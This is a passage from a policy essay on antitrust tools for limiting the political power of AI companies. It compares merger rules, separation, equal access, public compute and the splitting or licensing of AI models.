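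States provide another check. As federal agencies settled cases in the first half of 2026, state attorneys general challenged Nexstar's purchase of the broadcaster Tegna and Paramount's purchase of Warner Bros. Discovery, according to Law360's *States Stepping Up Merger Work In First Half Of 2026*. In September the states accepted concessions and dropped their challenge to the $110 billion Paramount deal, according to Law360's *States Settle Challenge Of Paramount's Warner Bros. Deal*. Most state attorneys general are elected politicians with partisan motives, but a company would need to influence many of them at once, which is harder than persuading a few people in Washington.

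### Designs between the two schools

Several proposals give political power some weight without asking judges to decide each case by its effect on democracy. In *The Effective Competition Standard* (2020), Marshall Steinbaum and Maurice Stucke propose that courts preserve competitive market structures and disperse private power throughout the supply chain, including in labor markets. Their standard would cover many more kinds of harm than the consumer welfare standard does. For example, a judge could rule against a merger that left suppliers with one powerful customer, even if shoppers paid less.

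Under the present statutes, a judge could still condemn only a merger, an agreement or exclusionary conduct, so the standard would not reach the AI-run firm. It would help more in AI markets that already have several suppliers, by making it easier to stop mergers or exclusive contracts that would reduce their number.

Merger reviewers could also count expected lobbying as a harm. Suppose a merger would save buyers $2 million a year but raise lobbying by $300,000 a year, which is within the range Cowgill and colleagues estimated by their second method. If each dollar of lobbying counts as a dollar of harm, the merger passes easily. If each counts as ten, because a law can be worth far more than the lobbying that won it, the harm is $3 million and the merger fails. Nobody knows the right multiplier, so an official could choose one to get the desired result. The method would also favor mergers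 between political opponents such as OpenAI and Anthropic, because their total spending might fall.

Narechania and Sitaraman propose rules for AI that would apply even without a merger or misconduct. They would apply separation and equal-access rules, like those for railroads and telephones, to the layers of the AI industry. A cloud company, for example, could not also own AI models. They also propose that the government provide some computing capacity as a public alternative to private cloud companies.

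Under a separation rule, Google might have to choose between its cloud business and its Gemini models, even though it built much of both itself. The two resulting companies would together have about as much money as before, and neither would be harmless. But they would no longer have the same interests, so a legislator considering a law on cloud computing could get advice from a large model developer that did not own a cloud business. The drawbacks might be serious, because Google designs its chips, data centers and models to work together, and some of the benefit of that would be lost. Hovenkamp points out that a strict separation rule for platforms would stop Nintendo from making Mario games for its own consoles.

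Requiring equal access sacrifices less efficiency but needs constant supervision. It would help companies like Windsurf that build their products on a competitor's model, and it might help a government whose supplier threatened to withdraw. But the Pentagon could have cited such a rule when Anthropic refused to allow surveillance of Americans. Whether that argument worked would depend on the rule's wording. A company that applied the same restrictions to every customer would satisfy a rule requiring equal treatment, but a duty to serve every lawful use would let the state demand any use that was legal.

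Public provision is the most direct way for a government to reduce its dependence on an AI supplier. If the government has its own data centers and staff who can run an open model, a supplier's threat to leave is much weaker. The staff can also advise ministers who would otherwise have to rely on the supplier. An older model might be good enough for paying pensions, though not for defense, and the government would still have to buy chips.

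The table compares the designs by what would trigger them, what they would do to an AI firm that grew without mergers or misconduct, and which sources of political leverage they would reduce.

| Design | Trigger | Effect on such a firm | Money | Information | Dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pitofsky's stricter merger rules | A merger | None | Slight reduction | Preserves some rival experts | Preserves existing alternatives |
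| Effective competition standard | A merger, agreement or exclusionary conduct | None | Some reduction if more rivals survive | Preserves some rival experts | Preserves existing alternatives |
| Counting expected lobbying | A merger | None | Slight reduction | Could make it worse | None |
| Separation | Owning two layers that the law keeps apart | Must sell one | Divides it between owners | Creates independent experts | Slight reduction |
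| Equal access | Controlling an input that others need | Must serve all on the same terms | Slight reduction | None | Reduces the threat of refusal |
| Public provision | A decision to fund it | Gains a public competitor | Slight reduction | Gives government its own experts | Largest reduction |

None of these would take much money from a company that earned it through low costs. The AI-run firm might not trigger separation or equal access either, unless it rented out its AI systems and other companies came to rely on them.

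### Dividing an AI company

Structural remedies are easier to apply to AI developers in one respect, because models can be copied. A court that splits an oil company has to decide which half gets each refinery. If it splits an AI developer, both halves can have a complete copy of every model, and customers can have two capable suppliers from the first day. The court would still have to divide the engineers, data centers and contracts. The split would disperse the owners' power, but each copy of a model would be as powerful as the original.

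A less drastic remedy would be to order the developer to license its model to a competitor. The HPE settlement suggests that a license may not be enough. The buyer of the software license could also hire up to 30 of Juniper's engineers and 25 of its salespeople. The antitrust staff had rejected a license as inadequate because it would leave the merged company's market share unchanged, and the states argued that the buyer would not become another Juniper by licensing software that was also available to others. Judge Pitts expected the license to help to some extent, but he also cited research by the economist John Kwoka, who found that merger remedies often fail to prevent price increases and that remedies that leave the merged company's structure intact do much worse than divestitures.

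A license to an AI model would lose value faster. If competitors can cheaply match the best model six months after it appears, as Goldstein and Salib argue, one copy gives the buyer only a brief advantage. To keep a second supplier close to the leader, a court would have to order the leader to share each new model. That order would weaken the leader's incentive to develop new models and put a judge in charge of a growing part of the industry. Pitofsky hoped antitrust would prevent this outcome by keeping private power from growing so large that the state had to manage it.

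Under his proposals, a merger rule that took account of combined size could also apply to the operator with 2 percent of every market if it tried to buy another giant. One of his examples of a merger that should worry an enforcer was General Motors with IBM, two giants that sold quite different products. The separation and equal-access rules for particular AI layers would probably never apply to the operator, because no customer depends on it. But a rule about giant mergers would share the loophole in Senator Kennedy's 1979 bill, which left a patient buyer free to collect small companies.
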